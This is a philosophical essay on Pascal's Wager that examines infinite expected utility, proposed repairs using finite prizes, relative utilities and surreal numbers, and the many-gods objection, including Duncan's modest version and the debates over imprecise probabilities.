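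The most damaging part of the objection is Duff's observation that no action can make it certain that a person will never come to believe. Going for a beer might end in conversion, and so might a career of devil worship. If the probability of conversion is above zero, multiplying it by the infinite reward gives ∞, so going for a beer has the same expected utility as going to mass. Hájek defends the positive probability with regularity, since "I will end up wagering for God" is not a contradiction. A Pascalian who uses regularity to defend the second premise can't easily object. And if every action has the same expected utility, decision theory gives no reason to choose one over another. Hájek takes this as a reason to reject infinite utilities of this kind.

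Hájek and Jackson describe a further version, which Hájek published in 2024. Someone still deliberating about the wager gives some probability to deciding in its favour, so they already have infinite expected utility and cannot increase it by deciding. Some philosophers hold that people cannot rationally assign probabilities to their own choices while making them. On that view the deliberator's expected utility is undefined, but this doesn't help Pascal, because ∞ does not exceed an undefined quantity.

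Hájek sets two requirements for any repair. Salvation must still outweigh every worldly good, however improbable God is, or the result would no longer be Pascal's argument. A smaller chance of salvation must also have a smaller expected utility, so that wagering outright beats tossing the coin. Ranking the two tickets also depends on this second requirement.

### Choosing the likelier ticket

George Schlesinger proposed the simplest repair in 1994, and Jordan later adopted it. When several options have infinite expected utility, one should choose the option most likely to bring the infinite reward. Under this rule, one should choose SAFE BET, because its chance of bringing the reward is 0.999999 rather than 0.000001. Méré should likewise wager outright instead of tossing the coin, since wagering outright gives him a probability p of salvation and the coin gives him only p/2.

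With rival gods, a person following the rule adds up, for each option, the probabilities of all the gods who would save them. In the three-gods table, this means comparing c, m and s. This rule is also the extra principle the believer needed against the generous god who saves everyone. If two options offer exactly the same chance of being saved, Askell says, a person needs another tie-breaker or can flip a coin.

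Pascal never states this rule, so Hájek thinks an argument that uses it is different from the wager. The rule also raises the question of what Méré's options are. He can't believe at will, so perhaps he should consider which is most likely to succeed: trying to believe, intending to believe or going to mass. Hájek and Jackson point out that none of these was a row in Pascal's table.

A deeper complaint is that Schlesinger's rule is ad hoc. For finite prizes, preferring the better chance is one of the axioms from which decision theorists derive the principle of maximising expected utility. For infinite prizes, Schlesinger first accepts that two options have equal expected utility, then prefers the one with the better chance anyway. Roy Sorensen and Edward McClennen objected to this, and Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, agrees that the rule needs a systematic theory of preferences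 to support it.

Suppose one coin toss brings an infinite reward on heads and 10,000 units of utility on tails, while another brings the same infinite reward on heads and a loss of 10,000 units on tails. The first is plainly better, since it is as good on heads and better on tails. Chen and Rubio (2020) use this example in *Surreal Decisions* to argue against standard expected utility, which gives both tosses a value of ∞. Schlesinger's rule also fails to rank the first toss higher, because both have the same chance of the infinite reward. The rule also provides no way to weigh a chance of heaven against a chance of hell, where the expected utility is undefined.

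### A very large finite prize

Duncan prefers to change the prize. He thinks the idea behind the wager is that salvation is incomparably good, and that ∞ is only one way to model this. A large enough finite number, H, can also model it. He suggests 100 to the power of 100 to the power of 100 as an example. SAFE BET is then worth 0.999999H and LONG SHOT 0.000001H, so SAFE BET has 999,999 times the expected utility. This approach needs no new rule and keeps the standard axioms.

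A finite prize can also outweigh worldly goods for every reader Pascal could hope to persuade. Hájek's version covers everyone who has lived or will live and who gives God's existence an ordinary positive probability. There are finitely many such people, so one of their probabilities is the smallest. A reward large enough to persuade the person with that probability will persuade everyone else. Suppose a worldly life is worth 100 whether or not God exists, and a pious life is worth H if God exists and 0 if not. Wagering for God is then better if pH is greater than 100, where p is the probability that God exists. If the most sceptical person gives God's existence a probability of one in a billion, any H above 100 billion is enough.

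Using the three-gods table, Duncan works out when Christianity beats unbelief. With H in place of ∞, the difference between their expected utilities is:

H(c − s) + d

Here d combines all the finite products, which concern only worldly pleasures. Christianity is better if c − s is greater than −d/H, which approaches zero as H grows. For practical purposes, Christianity beats unbelief if the Christian-favouring god is more probable than the sceptic-favouring one, and loses if it is less probable. If the two are equally probable, the terms in H cancel exactly, which was impossible with the original ∞, and the worldly pleasures in d determine which option is better.

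Hájek objects that a finite reward can't be what Pascal meant by salvation, because a larger one is always possible. As Duncan puts it, God would be a satisficer, someone who settles for what is good enough, and this seems to conflict with divine perfection. Rival sects could also keep outbidding one another, each claiming that its god offers a larger reward. Duncan replies that both worries take the number H too literally, since it represents how salvation compares with worldly goods, not how much happiness God gives. If a particular value of H is too small to far outweigh worldly goods, one can pick a larger value.

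This reply answers the charge about God's perfection better than it answers a sceptic. Pascal offered one prize that would outweigh a worldly life at every positive probability. Duncan offers, for each probability, some prize that would outweigh it. A sceptic who gives God's existence a probability of 1/H gets an expected value of 1 from salvation, and raising H in response looks like changing the offer after hearing the bid. (If the sceptic's probability is itself "arbitrarily small", Duncan would call the expected utility indeterminate.)

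### Relative utilities

Bartha keeps infinite value but expresses it as a ratio. In ordinary cases the utility of A relative to B is:

U(A, B; Z) = (U(A) − U(Z)) / (U(B) − U(Z))

Z is a base point from which A and B are measured, and it is no better than either. If A is worth 30, B is worth 50 and Z is worth 10, the ratio is 20/40, or ½, so the person is indifferent between having A for certain and a gamble with an even chance of B or Z.

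The formula can't be applied directly to salvation, because ∞/∞ has no value. Bartha therefore defines the ratio from preferences between gambles. As before, infinite relative utility means being willing to give up a dollar for any chance of salvation, here with Z as the fallback. The method then has three steps:

1. Choose Z, and find the best outcome in the decision table.
2. Replace each outcome by its utility relative to the best one.
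3. Multiply by the probabilities, add, and choose the option with the largest total.

Relative to the infinite prize, which is the best outcome in the lottery, the prize itself has a utility of 1 and anything finite has a utility of 0. SAFE BET therefore has a relative utility of 0.999999 and LONG SHOT has 0.000001. Wagering for God has a relative utility of p, tossing a coin has p/2 and wagering against God has 0. With rival gods, the values are c for Christianity, m for Islam and s for unbelief. Schlesinger's rule gives the same answers, but here they follow from a general theory that keeps every standard axiom except continuity.

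Relative utilities also deal with hell. When each god rewards one group and damns the rest, the ordinary expected utilities are all ∞ − ∞. Bartha uses damnation as the base point, with a score of 0, and gives salvation a score of 1. A finite life in which no god exists scores 1 if the person would never risk hell for a chance to exchange that life for heaven, and 0 otherwise. If it scores 1, the totals for Christianity, Islam and unbelief are c + n, m + n and s + n, where n is the probability that no god exists. If it scores 0, they are c, m and s. In both cases, the option with the most probable god ranks highest.

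The method has several drawbacks. It gives up continuity, as any theory that keeps Pascal's preference for salvation must. A table of utilities relative to salvation gives every worldly outcome the same score of 0, so if c and s are equal, it can't show which life is more enjoyable, and a person needs another table to find out. Since the method starts from Pascal's preferences, it gives Méré no reason to adopt them.

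The choice of base point can also change the answer. Bartha imagines two gods who each offer an endless life. Argle's has large but finite happiness at each moment, and Bargle's has infinite happiness at each moment. Bartha would not risk Argle's paradise for a small chance of Bargle's if losing meant falling back on a finite life. For someone who agrees, the two paradises have a relative utility of 1, so they should wager for the more probable god. Someone who would take the risk should wager for Bargle however improbable he is. An angel who already lives forever might reasonably take the risk, because the angel's fallback is much better. Bartha treats his preference as a matter of taste and offers no argument for it.

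### Surreal numbers

The remaining repair replaces ∞ with a surreal number, which behaves more like an ordinary number. The mathematician John Conway discovered the surreal numbers in the 1970s. Each is defined by a left set and a right set of earlier numbers, and is larger than everything in the left set and smaller than everything in the right. If both sets are empty, the number is 0. If the left set contains only 0 and the right set is empty, it is 1. Putting 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on in the left set and nothing in the right gives ω, which is larger than every ordinary number. Putting 0 in the left set and 1, ½, ¼ and so on in the right gives 1/ω, an infinitesimal.

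The usual rules of arithmetic apply to these numbers, so half of ω is less than ω, ω + 1 is more than ω, and ω − ω is 0. If the prize is worth ω, SAFE BET is worth 0.999999ω and LONG SHOT 0.000001ω. Tossing a coin for God is worth about half as much as wagering outright, though both values are infinite. The coin tosses that were counterexamples to Schlesinger's rule are also ranked correctly, at 0.5ω + 5,000 and 0.5ω − 5,000. A coin that brings heaven with probability 0.9 and hell with probability 0.1 is worth 0.8ω, rather than having an undefined value.

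Chen and Rubio apply this to an agent who takes three gods seriously. Zeus saves his own followers and damns everyone else. Athena saves everyone. Apollo saves atheists and damns all believers, including his own. If there is no god, every option leads to a life worth 100.

| | Zeus | Athena | Apollo | No god |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow Zeus | ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
| Follow Athena | −ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
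| Follow Apollo | −ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
| Atheism | −ω | ω | ω | 100 |

In their first example, the probabilities are 0.5 for Zeus, 0.3 for Athena, 0.1 for Apollo and 0.1 for no god. The expected utilities are:

- Follow Zeus: 0.5ω + 0.3ω − 0.1ω + 10 = 0.7ω + 10
- Atheism: −0.5ω + 0.3ω + 0.1ω + 10 = −0.1ω + 10
- Follow Athena or Apollo: −0.5ω + 0.3ω − 0.1ω + 10 = −0.3ω + 10

The agent should follow Zeus. If the probabilities are instead 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, atheism has an expected value of 0.3ω + 50, following Zeus has 0.1ω + 50, and following either of the others has −0.1ω + 50, so the agent should be an atheist.

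In this second set of probabilities, which Chen and Rubio describe as favouring atheism, the 0.5 for no god does not affect the ranking because that column adds 50 to every row. Atheism beats following Zeus because Apollo, at 0.2, is more probable than Zeus, at 0.1. If both had probability 0.1 and Athena had 0.3, following Zeus and atheism would each be worth 0.3ω + 50. The infinite stakes on which they differ would cancel exactly, so a small worldly advantage could decide between them.

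Chen and Rubio acknowledge that much of this could be done with Duncan's large finite number. To show what surreal numbers add, they describe Theresa, who gives Odin a probability of 0.6 and Ra 0.4, and who would not follow Ra for any amount of money. With a finite prize H, Odin's advantage is 0.2H, and since each extra dollar is worth the same to her, some finite bribe would exceed it. With an infinite prize ω, the advantage is 0.2ω, which no finite bribe can match. Theresa may be unusual, but her preferences seem coherent, and a finite model misdescribes them.

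With surreal numbers, however, some infinities are infinitely larger than others, so rival gods can again outbid each other. When Chen and Rubio give Apollo's reward to atheists a much larger infinity than anything Zeus offers or threatens, atheism has the higher expected value even though Zeus has a probability of 0.5 and Apollo only 0.1. The result would be the same if Apollo's probability were one in a trillion. The critic can therefore revive the ambitious objection by imagining a god who offers an infinitely larger reward. The believer can respond by giving that god an infinitesimal probability, which restores Zeus's lead in Chen and Rubio's example, but an atheist can do the same to Pascal's God. A probability of 1/ω multiplied by a reward of ω comes to 1, and worldly pleasures may well be worth more than that.

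Chen and Rubio conclude that the wager is mathematically coherent, but that people still need evidence about how probable the gods are before they can use the calculation to decide anything. The same is true of the other repairs once two or more gods offer rewards on the same scale.

### Is salvation still the best thing possible?

Hájek thinks that the repairs all run into trouble with Pascal's theology. Pascal wants the addition property of ∞ (∞ + 1 = ∞), because nothing could improve on salvation. But the multiplication property (½ × ∞ = ∞) makes tossing a coin as good as wagering outright. This leads to a dilemma:

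- If the value of salvation has both properties, the wager is invalid.
- If it has neither, the wager can be valid, but something better than salvation is conceivable.

A reward of H is worse than H + 1, and a reward of ω is worse than ω + 1 and infinitely worse than ω², which is infinitely worse than ω³. Hájek tried to avoid this problem by giving every outcome an earthly value and a heavenly value, and comparing the heavenly values first, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter. Salvation has the maximum heavenly value of 1. Wagering for God then has a heavenly expectation of p and tossing a coin has p/2, and no amount of earthly pleasure can make up the difference. But God could have created a third kind of value that outranks both and makes salvation trivial by comparison. Supposing that human beings can enjoy only so much happiness doesn't help, because one can then ask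 why God did not create them with a greater capacity.

Bartha believes that relative utilities escape the dilemma. They assign no number to salvation itself, so there is no number to increase. Relative to any earthly good, salvation's value is ∞, and in his system ∞ + 1 is still ∞. Yet measured against salvation itself, a one-half chance of salvation is worth only half as much. One could still ask whether some further reward might be infinitely better than salvation, as Bargle's paradise is supposed to be. Bartha replies that his theory neither requires nor rules out such a reward. That seems enough to answer Hájek's formal challenge, though the claim that nothing could be better than salvation then has to come from theology.

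Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, find it far more plausible that a good chance of an infinite reward beats a poor one than that salvation is the best thing possible. If a defender of the wager can't keep both claims, they would give up the second. Other writers have tried to make this easier to accept. Michael Rota suggests that salvation could be the best thing for human beings as they are, even if greater goods are conceivable. Sylvia Wenmackers points out that a larger number on a utility scale need not correspond to any possible reward. Chen and Rubio doubt that it is rational to regard salvation with an apple as no better than salvation without one. Hájek has since proposed a version that keeps salvation unsurpassable by giving damnation a utility of −∞, but Pascal seems to have thought of damnation as a finite loss.

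Jackson and Rogers are right that an argument can be good even if Pascal would have disowned it. Their version gives a reason to pay attention to infinite consequences, but it doesn't guarantee that Christianity is the best bet. They assume that a person can live forever but can't feel infinite happiness at any one moment. Hájek had already considered such cases, comparing a bottomless cup of mediocre coffee with a bottomless glass of superb cognac. Both give infinite pleasure in total, but if the coffee gives one unit a minute and the cognac two, the cognac is better on average. Jackson and Rogers likewise compare expected utilities over longer and longer periods and look for the value their ratio approaches.

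In their example, a man named Peter chooses between eight simplified worldviews. He gives atheism a probability of 0.5, and it leads after a hundred years. After ten thousand years, Buddhism and a view loosely based on Plato share the lead, and after a hundred trillion years Buddhism leads alone. But Peter's versions of these three views offer only finite rewards, so in the long run his choice depends on the five with endless afterlives. He gives those five the following figures, with happiness and suffering measured per period of time.

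| Worldview | Probability | Happiness for the saved | Suffering for the damned | Long-run ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 0.20 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Mormonism | 0.03 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Hinduism | 0.03 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Islam | 0.03 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Christianity | 0.01 | 10 | 20 | 3 |

Atheism also ends with a ratio of 2, because Peter would be saved as an atheist if universalism were true. Islam ranks first because his version of it has a worse hell than Mormonism or Hinduism, although he thinks it no more probable than either. Each exclusive religion's advantage over unbelief is its probability multiplied by the sum of its happiness and its suffering, which is 0.03 × 30 = 0.9 for Islam and 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 for Christianity. If the hell in Peter's Christianity involved 81 units of suffering instead of 20, Christianity's advantage would be 0.91 and it would rank first, despite being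 a third as probable as Islam. The method thus ranks LONG SHOT below SAFE BET when the prizes are the same, but a less probable religion can still outrank a more probable one if its hell is sufficiently worse.

### Beliefs that settle down

All of these repairs treat the wager as a single decision with fixed probabilities. But people who follow Pascal's advice to unbelievers are supposed to become more confident that God exists, and they can then reconsider the wager with a higher probability. Bartha applied this idea to rival gods in *Many Gods, Many Wagers* (2012), using the replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory. In biology, the model describes how types of animal that reproduce more successfully than average take up a growing share of a population. In Bartha (2018), *Pascal's Wager and the Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, wagers for different gods compete in a similar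 way for a person's adherence, until the person's probabilities reach an equilibrium and stop changing.

The standard replicator rule shows how this works. In each round, a god's new probability is its old probability multiplied by the payoff of wagering for that god, divided by the average payoff. With relative utilities, the payoff is simply the chance of salvation. Suppose there are two jealous gods, A with a probability of 0.6 and B with 0.4. Wagering for A has a payoff of 0.6 and wagering for B has 0.4, so the average is (0.6 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.52. After one round:

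- A: (0.6 × 0.6) / 0.52 ≈ 0.69
- B: (0.4 × 0.4) / 0.52 ≈ 0.31

A's probability is about 0.84 after two rounds and 0.96 after three. Each round squares the ratio between the two probabilities, so any initial lead eventually becomes near certainty. If A and B both begin at exactly 0.5, their probabilities don't change, but this equilibrium is unstable.

Under this rule, a god who saves everyone loses probability to a jealous god. Suppose the generous god has a probability of 0.9 and the jealous god 0.1. Wagering for the jealous god wins whichever god exists, so its expected payoff is 1, while wagering for the generous god has an expected payoff of only 0.9. After one round the jealous god's probability rises from 0.1 to about 0.11, and it keeps rising towards 1. The essay in The Philosophers' Magazine sums this up as "Nice gods finish last" and suggests that it might help explain why belief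 in jealous gods is so common.

This model is interesting as an explanation of how religious beliefs spread, but less convincing as an answer to the many-gods objection. A rises from 0.6 to 0.96 because of the prospect of reward, without any new evidence about A, and someone who thinks that beliefs should follow the evidence will regard each round as further self-deception. The model also does not favour religion in particular. If there are several jealous gods and the one who favours sceptics starts with the highest probability, the same rule leads to stable unbelief. Sober, who lets people revise both their belief in God and their views about whom God rewards, also finds that different starting points lead to different stable end points.

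## Two opposed gods of nearly equal probability

Once probability counts, a critic's objection to the wager works only if a god who favours sceptics is about as probable as the one who rewards belief, not merely possible. A table shows how close the two probabilities must be.

Suppose that god A, with probability p, gives a reward H to people who believe, and god B, with probability q, gives the same reward to people who do not. A believer loses an amount c of worldly pleasure, whether A, B or neither exists. (In Duncan's tables, c was a probability.) H is large but finite, because if it were infinite, believing and not believing would have equal expected value whenever p and q were both above zero.

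| | God A (p) | God B (q) | Neither (1 − p − q) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe | H − c | −c | −c | pH − c |
| Do not believe | 0 | H | 0 | qH |

Belief is better if pH − c is greater than qH. Moving the terms around gives the condition:

p − q > c/H

Let H be 10¹² and c be 50. The threshold c/H is then 5 × 10⁻¹¹, or one in twenty billion. Three cases show how it works:

- If p = q, the two rewards cancel and unbelief is better by 50, the worldly cost of believing.
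- If p = 0.00002 and q = 0.00001, belief is worth 20,000,000 − 50 and unbelief is worth 10,000,000, so belief is better by 9,999,950.
- If the two probabilities change places, unbelief is better by 10,000,050.

The probabilities in the second case come from Duncan, who uses them to show that a wager with a finite prize can still require belief in a very improbable god. The worldly burden of belief determines the choice only if p equals q or exceeds it by less than one in twenty billion. When q is 0.00001, that margin is five millionths of q.

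A bigger prize makes cancellation harder. If H is 10¹⁵, the threshold falls to 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. If each god also takes H away from people who choose wrongly, the threshold halves to c/(2H). This is awkward for the critic, because the large stakes are also the reason the wager is hard to ignore.

### The principle of indifference

It is hard to see where such a fine balance could come from. The usual answer is the principle of indifference, the rule of equal probabilities that Pascal seems to have used to get his even odds. In *Betting on God*, Armour-Garb (1999) describes the many-gods problem as one of selecting among "equi-probable gods", and critics who say that the gods "cancel out" seem to assume equal probabilities too.

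The rule is attractive because giving god A a larger probability than god B looks arbitrary when nothing favours A. But the probabilities it assigns depend on how a person divides up the possibilities. Suppose there is certainly a god of one kind or the other. Someone who lists two possibilities, a god who rewards belief and a god who rewards unbelief, gives each a probability of 1/2. Someone else lists three, because a god might reward belief out of respect for loyalty or out of respect for humility. Each now gets 1/3, so the gods who reward belief have 2/3 between them. With a prize of 10¹², the expected value of belief is then higher by about 333 billion. An unbeliever can reverse this by subdividing the gods who reward unbelief instead, and neither person needs any new evidence about the gods to do so.

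One could apply the rule only to possibilities that are alike in every relevant respect, as the faces of a die are. Some rivals may qualify. Mougin and Sober imagined an undiscovered law of nature that gives atheists eternal pleasure after death and theists eternal pain, a possibility that Jackson and Rogers call "Atheism+". The opposite law is just as easy to imagine. Nobody has evidence for either, so treating them as equally probable seems reasonable. The pair then adds the same amount to both rows, so the choice depends on the rest of the table.

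The Christian-favouring god is supported by scripture and two thousand years of theology, while the sceptic-favouring god is supported by an argument about intellectual honesty. Both may be poor evidence, but the two gods cancel only if the evidence for each is equally poor to within one in twenty billion.

Averaging over a range of probabilities does not avoid the problem. Duncan (2003), in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?*, considers a lottery ticket whose chance of winning lies between a and b. Giving equal weight to evenly spaced points in the range, he values the ticket at (a + b)/2 times the prize. If a person can say only that p and q each lie between 0 and 0.001, both average 0.0005 and the stakes cancel. But if the upper limit for p is 0.0011, p averages 0.00055 and the expected value of belief is higher by about 50 million. The result depends on a difference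 of 0.0001 in the upper limit, and nobody could defend a limit for the probability of a god that precisely.

The average also depends on the scale. The ordinary midpoint between one in a billion and one in a thousand is about one in two thousand, but on a logarithmic scale it is one in a million.

### Not knowing which god is more probable

People who call two such gods equally probable may mean only that they cannot tell which is more probable. This weaker claim affects the calculation differently.

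If two lottery tickets offer the same prize and each has exactly one chance in a thousand of winning, a free cup of coffee with the first makes it the better choice. But if the first is instead for a village raffle that has sold an unknown number of tickets, and the second is for a national lottery with an unknown number of winners, a person may have no idea which is more likely to win. The coffee then doesn't make the village ticket the better choice, because the difference between the two chances could matter far more.

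The worldly loss from belief is like the coffee. If p and q are equal, the advantage of belief is −50, so this loss alone makes belief the worse option. If p and q can each be anything from 0 to 0.001, the advantage of belief can be anything from about minus one billion to about plus one billion. Removing the loss of 50 would hardly change that range. The calculation then favours neither option, but it doesn't show that they are equally good. The stakes have not cancelled, so Méré cannot set them aside and compare a worldly life with a pious one.

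Rinard argues in *Pascal's Wager and Imprecise Probability* (2018) that, with only one god and an infinite prize, the wager still works if the god's probability is a range above zero. With two opposed gods, some pairs of probabilities make belief the better choice and others make unbelief the better choice.

Someone can be unsure how large p and q are but still be confident about which is larger. They might not know whether p is one in a thousand or one in a billion, yet be confident that it is twice q. Belief then has the higher expected utility for every value of p in that range. The critic therefore has to show that people cannot tell which god is more probable, not just that they cannot put a number on either probability.

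Philosophers also dispute how to choose when probabilities are imprecise. Hájek suggested that one option is definitely better only if its lowest possible expected utility is higher than the other's highest. Duncan objects with an example of two free lottery tickets. The first pays $3,000 with a probability between 0 and 2/3, so its expected value is between $0 and $2,000. The second pays $5,997 with a probability between 1/3 and 1, so its expected value is between $1,999 and $5,997. Because the ranges overlap by one dollar, Hájek's rule does not rank the tickets, although the second is surely better.

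Duncan prefers to take the standard rules for choosing without probabilities and apply them to expected utilities. Maximin picks the option whose worst expected utility is highest. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the other is smallest. The optimism-pessimism rule picks the option with the highest weighted average of its best and worst expected utilities, and the table below weights them equally. The prize is again 10¹² and the cost 50.

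| Rule | p and q both between 0 and 0.001 | Upper limit for p raised to 0.0011 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Unbelief | Unbelief |
| Minimax regret | Unbelief | Belief |
| Optimism-pessimism | Unbelief | Belief |

When the ranges are identical, the cost of 50 determines the choice under all three rules, just as it would if the gods were equally probable. A small change to one limit makes the rules give different answers. Ignorance about the probabilities can therefore produce something like cancellation under these rules, but only if a person's ranges match exactly, which is no easier to justify than exactly equal probabilities.

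### Duncan's modest objection

Duncan defends a version of the many-gods objection that does not assume the two gods are equally probable. He calls it "modest", in contrast to the ambitious objection, because it claims only that people are in no position to judge the Christian-favouring god more probable. Pascal addressed readers who lacked sufficient evidence that God exists, and Duncan argues that such readers also lack sufficient evidence about what God requires for salvation.

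Duncan begins with scripture, which favours Christianity. The New Testament at least claims to report evidence for a god who saves Christians, while no scripture supports a god who saves sceptics. Duncan considers this evidence extremely weak because the Gospels are inconsistent in places, their writers were not eyewitnesses and wrote decades after the events, and other religions have scriptures and miracles too. He does not argue for this assessment in detail, so a reader who trusts the Gospels more can reject the objection here. But even weak evidence could decide the wager for Christianity, because the prize is so large that a tiny advantage in probability is enough. Duncan therefore needs a consideration that favours the god who saves sceptics.

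Duncan next argues against exclusivist gods on moral grounds. He argues that no finite person could deserve infinite punishment, least of all for an innocent belief. A god who only annihilates people is less cruel, but he still withholds an incomparable good for an arbitrary reason. Philip Quinn had replied that nobody deserves an infinite reward either, so salvation is always a gift, and people who do not receive it have no grounds for complaint. Duncan answers with the example of a teacher who gives Halloween candy to every child except one with red hair. None of the children deserved candy, but the teacher has still treated that child unfairly.

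The example answers Quinn's point about desert, though it may seem at first only to restate the unfairness. It does not prove that an exclusivist god is impossible, and Duncan does not say that it does. Some believers hold that God's morality differs from ours. Jackson and Rogers collect other defences of hell, including the views that people choose it freely and that the damned go on sinning there forever. Jackson and Rogers need only some chance that one of these defences is right. Duncan accepts that exclusivist gods keep a positive probability, which he puts at a small fraction of 1% at most.

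This low upper bound supports his argument less than he suggests. Two probabilities below 0.001 can still differ by up to twenty million times the threshold of 5 × 10⁻¹¹, which undermines his reasoning that any difference between two very improbable gods must be tiny. Small probabilities can also be easy to compare. For example, a ticket in a lottery of a million plainly has a better chance of winning than a ticket in a lottery of two million.

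The moral argument so far counts against both gods, because the sceptic-favouring god is an exclusivist too. Duncan separates them by appealing to the virtue of respecting evidence. The wager assumes that the evidence for God is insufficient, so an unbeliever who declines to believe is reasoning well. A god who rewards this person is at least rewarding a virtue. Duncan asks whether a perfect god would provide too little evidence for Christianity and then save only Christians. He also asks whether such a god would provide too little evidence of his own existence and then save those who respected the lack of it. Duncan would answer no to both, but finds a yes to the second less preposterous.

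That comparison is persuasive, but it supports a slightly different god from the one in Duncan's table. Duncan's sceptic-favouring god saves even careless atheists who have never thought about religion, and annihilates even careful believers who think their evidence is good. A god who valued respect for evidence would instead save those believers and annihilate those atheists. He would still threaten Méré, who by his own account has too little evidence and would believe for the sake of the reward. But the same god might favour belief for a reader who finds the evidence stronger.

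The last step is to weigh scripture against these moral considerations. Duncan says that human judgement is not precise enough to find, say, a 0.001% advantage for either god. The only responsible verdict is that we do not know which is more probable, so the wager supports neither belief nor unbelief. The objection is strongest here, because it is hard to see how anyone could measure a Gospel and an argument about intellectual virtue on a common scale. But the verdict depends on who does the weighing. Someone who finds the argument from virtue unconvincing may rank the gods without such precision. Duncan's earlier rules for imprecise probabilities are also in tension with this conclusion, because minimax regret can give an answer once a person sets limits on p and q.

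Duncan considers several ways to restore Christianity's lead. One is to say that God saves people for asking forgiveness, so belief matters only as a step towards asking. Duncan replies that remorse is what counts morally, and that a god who ignored it unless people addressed it to him would be a legalist or a narcissist. Another way is to replace the Christian-favouring god with one who saves all theists. This god is less arbitrary, but he loses most of the support of scripture, which usually describes a god who favours those who believe in it.

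A defender could also say that the gods might be morally imperfect, in which case moral arguments do not count against them. Duncan replies that Christian scripture describes a perfect god and so gives no support to an imperfect one. That reply seems hasty, because an unjust god who favoured Christians might well have inspired a text that tells people to become Christians, while an unjust god who favoured sceptics would have had less reason to. The New Testament could therefore be evidence for the first god over the second even if it describes neither accurately.

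William Lane Craig, a Christian philosopher, denies that unbelief is innocent. He holds that people reject Christianity because they love darkness, never because they lack arguments. Duncan finds this generalisation unfair and points out that it cannot help the wager, since Pascal's argument is for people who do lack sufficient evidence. Duncan argues that saving only Christians makes moral sense if God has given everyone good evidence for Christianity. In his view, the wager's mistake is to take such a god seriously while assuming that the evidence is not good enough.

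### Living traditions and genuine options

Many defenders of the wager try to exclude the sceptic-favouring god from consideration at the outset. Jordan tried this by appealing to live hypotheses, and he also proposed that a hypothesis deserves weight only if a living tradition supports it. Lawrence Pasternack (2012) explains the reasoning in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager: A Decision Theoretic Response*. Generations of our "epistemic peers", people whose judgement deserves as much respect as our own, have examined the traditional religions, but nobody has examined a newly invented god in this way.

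Pasternack, who also wants to defend the wager, rejects Jordan's test. Thomas Aquinas and Isaac Newton may have been equally clever, but Newton knew more about motion, and his law of inertia undermines Aquinas's argument for a first mover. Tradition also taught that demons cause disease. The first Christians and Muslims had no tradition behind them, so by Jordan's test they should have rejected their own religions.

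Saka (2001), in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection*, attacks Jordan's test on epistemological and anthropological grounds. His article for the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Pascal's Wager about God*, adds that nobody has clearly defined a "genuine option". If the test excludes a hypothesis because someone finds it bizarre, it is hard to distinguish from prejudice. Saka also describes an atheistic kind of Buddhism in which people reach nirvana by clearing their minds of thoughts, including belief in God. Buddhism is older than Christianity, so restricting the table to traditional religions does not remove every rival that rewards unbelief.

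Another suggestion is to draw up a shortlist using evidence and then choose from it by expected utility. Roy Sorensen objected that it is irrational to dismiss an acknowledged possibility, however unlikely, if the stakes are high enough. A shortlist can also reverse the result. Suppose the Christian-favouring god has a probability of 0.00002, and a hundred gods who reward unbelief have a probability of 0.000001 each. Their total is 0.0001, so with a prize of 10¹², the expected utility of unbelief is higher by about 80 million. If the shortlist leaves out everything below 0.00001, all hundred are excluded and belief is ahead by about 20 million.

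Rescher and the philosopher James Franklin instead argue that the wager was sound, but only for Pascal's contemporaries, for whom Catholicism and unbelief were the only serious possibilities. Saka answers that educated French people of the 1600s knew about Islam from the Crusades, about paganism from ancient literature and the Americas, and about Protestantism from several wars of religion. They may have dismissed all of these religions, but that does not make the dismissal reasonable.

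### Simplicity and evidence

William Lycan and George Schlesinger accept that there are many possible gods and try to rank them as scientists rank theories. Countless curves fit any finite set of measurements, and scientists prefer the simplest. Lycan and Schlesinger argue that an invented god with peculiar demands is likewise a needlessly complicated hypothesis. Schlesinger also appeals to testimony, to the sublimity of the traditional God, and to the principle of sufficient reason, which holds that everything has an explanation.

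This approach suits the condition p − q > c/H well. Lycan and Schlesinger need to show only that p exceeds q by more than one in twenty billion, not that God is probable, and even a mild preference for simplicity could produce that difference. The approach also avoids giving any rival a probability of zero.

Armour-Garb nevertheless argues that the strategy fails, though he thinks the many-gods problem has another solution. Saka objects that Schlesinger's evidence begs the question, because people who accept a form of the principle of sufficient reason strong enough to lead to God are probably theists already, while people who do not accept it have no reason to think theism more probable than atheistic Buddhism.

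Simplicity also seems more useful for ranking gods than for ranking their terms for salvation. It may count against a god who cares about the colour of people's slippers. But "God saves those who believe" and "God saves those who respect the evidence" are about equally simple, and either could be true of a single all-powerful creator. Méré cannot infer from a preference for a simple god which of these policies that god would adopt.

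### Tricksters and purple slippers

Pasternack thinks that appeals to tradition or doctrine will not move an unbeliever, so he looks for reasons to exclude rival gods that anyone who takes the wager seriously must accept. He proposes several:

- The outcome must depend on the choice in a stable way. The Norse trickster Loki might reward one follower and reject another on a whim, so nobody can fill in his column of the table.
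- The choice must make a difference, which rules out betting on a god who saves everyone.
- The hypothesis must not undermine the reasoning behind the bet. A person who chooses to believe in an all-powerful deceiver can no longer trust the calculation that led to that choice.
- The universe must be just. Immanuel Kant held that practical reason presupposes a final match between happiness and moral worth. A god who saves only people who wear purple slippers indoors would violate it.

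Without the last of these, Pasternack thinks the purple-slipper god would be devastating, because each exact shade of purple could have its own god.

The tests work against some of the less serious invented gods, but they are less effective against the one that matters most here, a god who favours sceptics. Such a god can be stable, treats believers and unbelievers differently, and does not deceive anyone about arithmetic. If the universe must reward moral worth, any god who saves people for their beliefs, including Pascal's, also has trouble passing. A god who rewards respect for evidence has at least as good a claim to pass.

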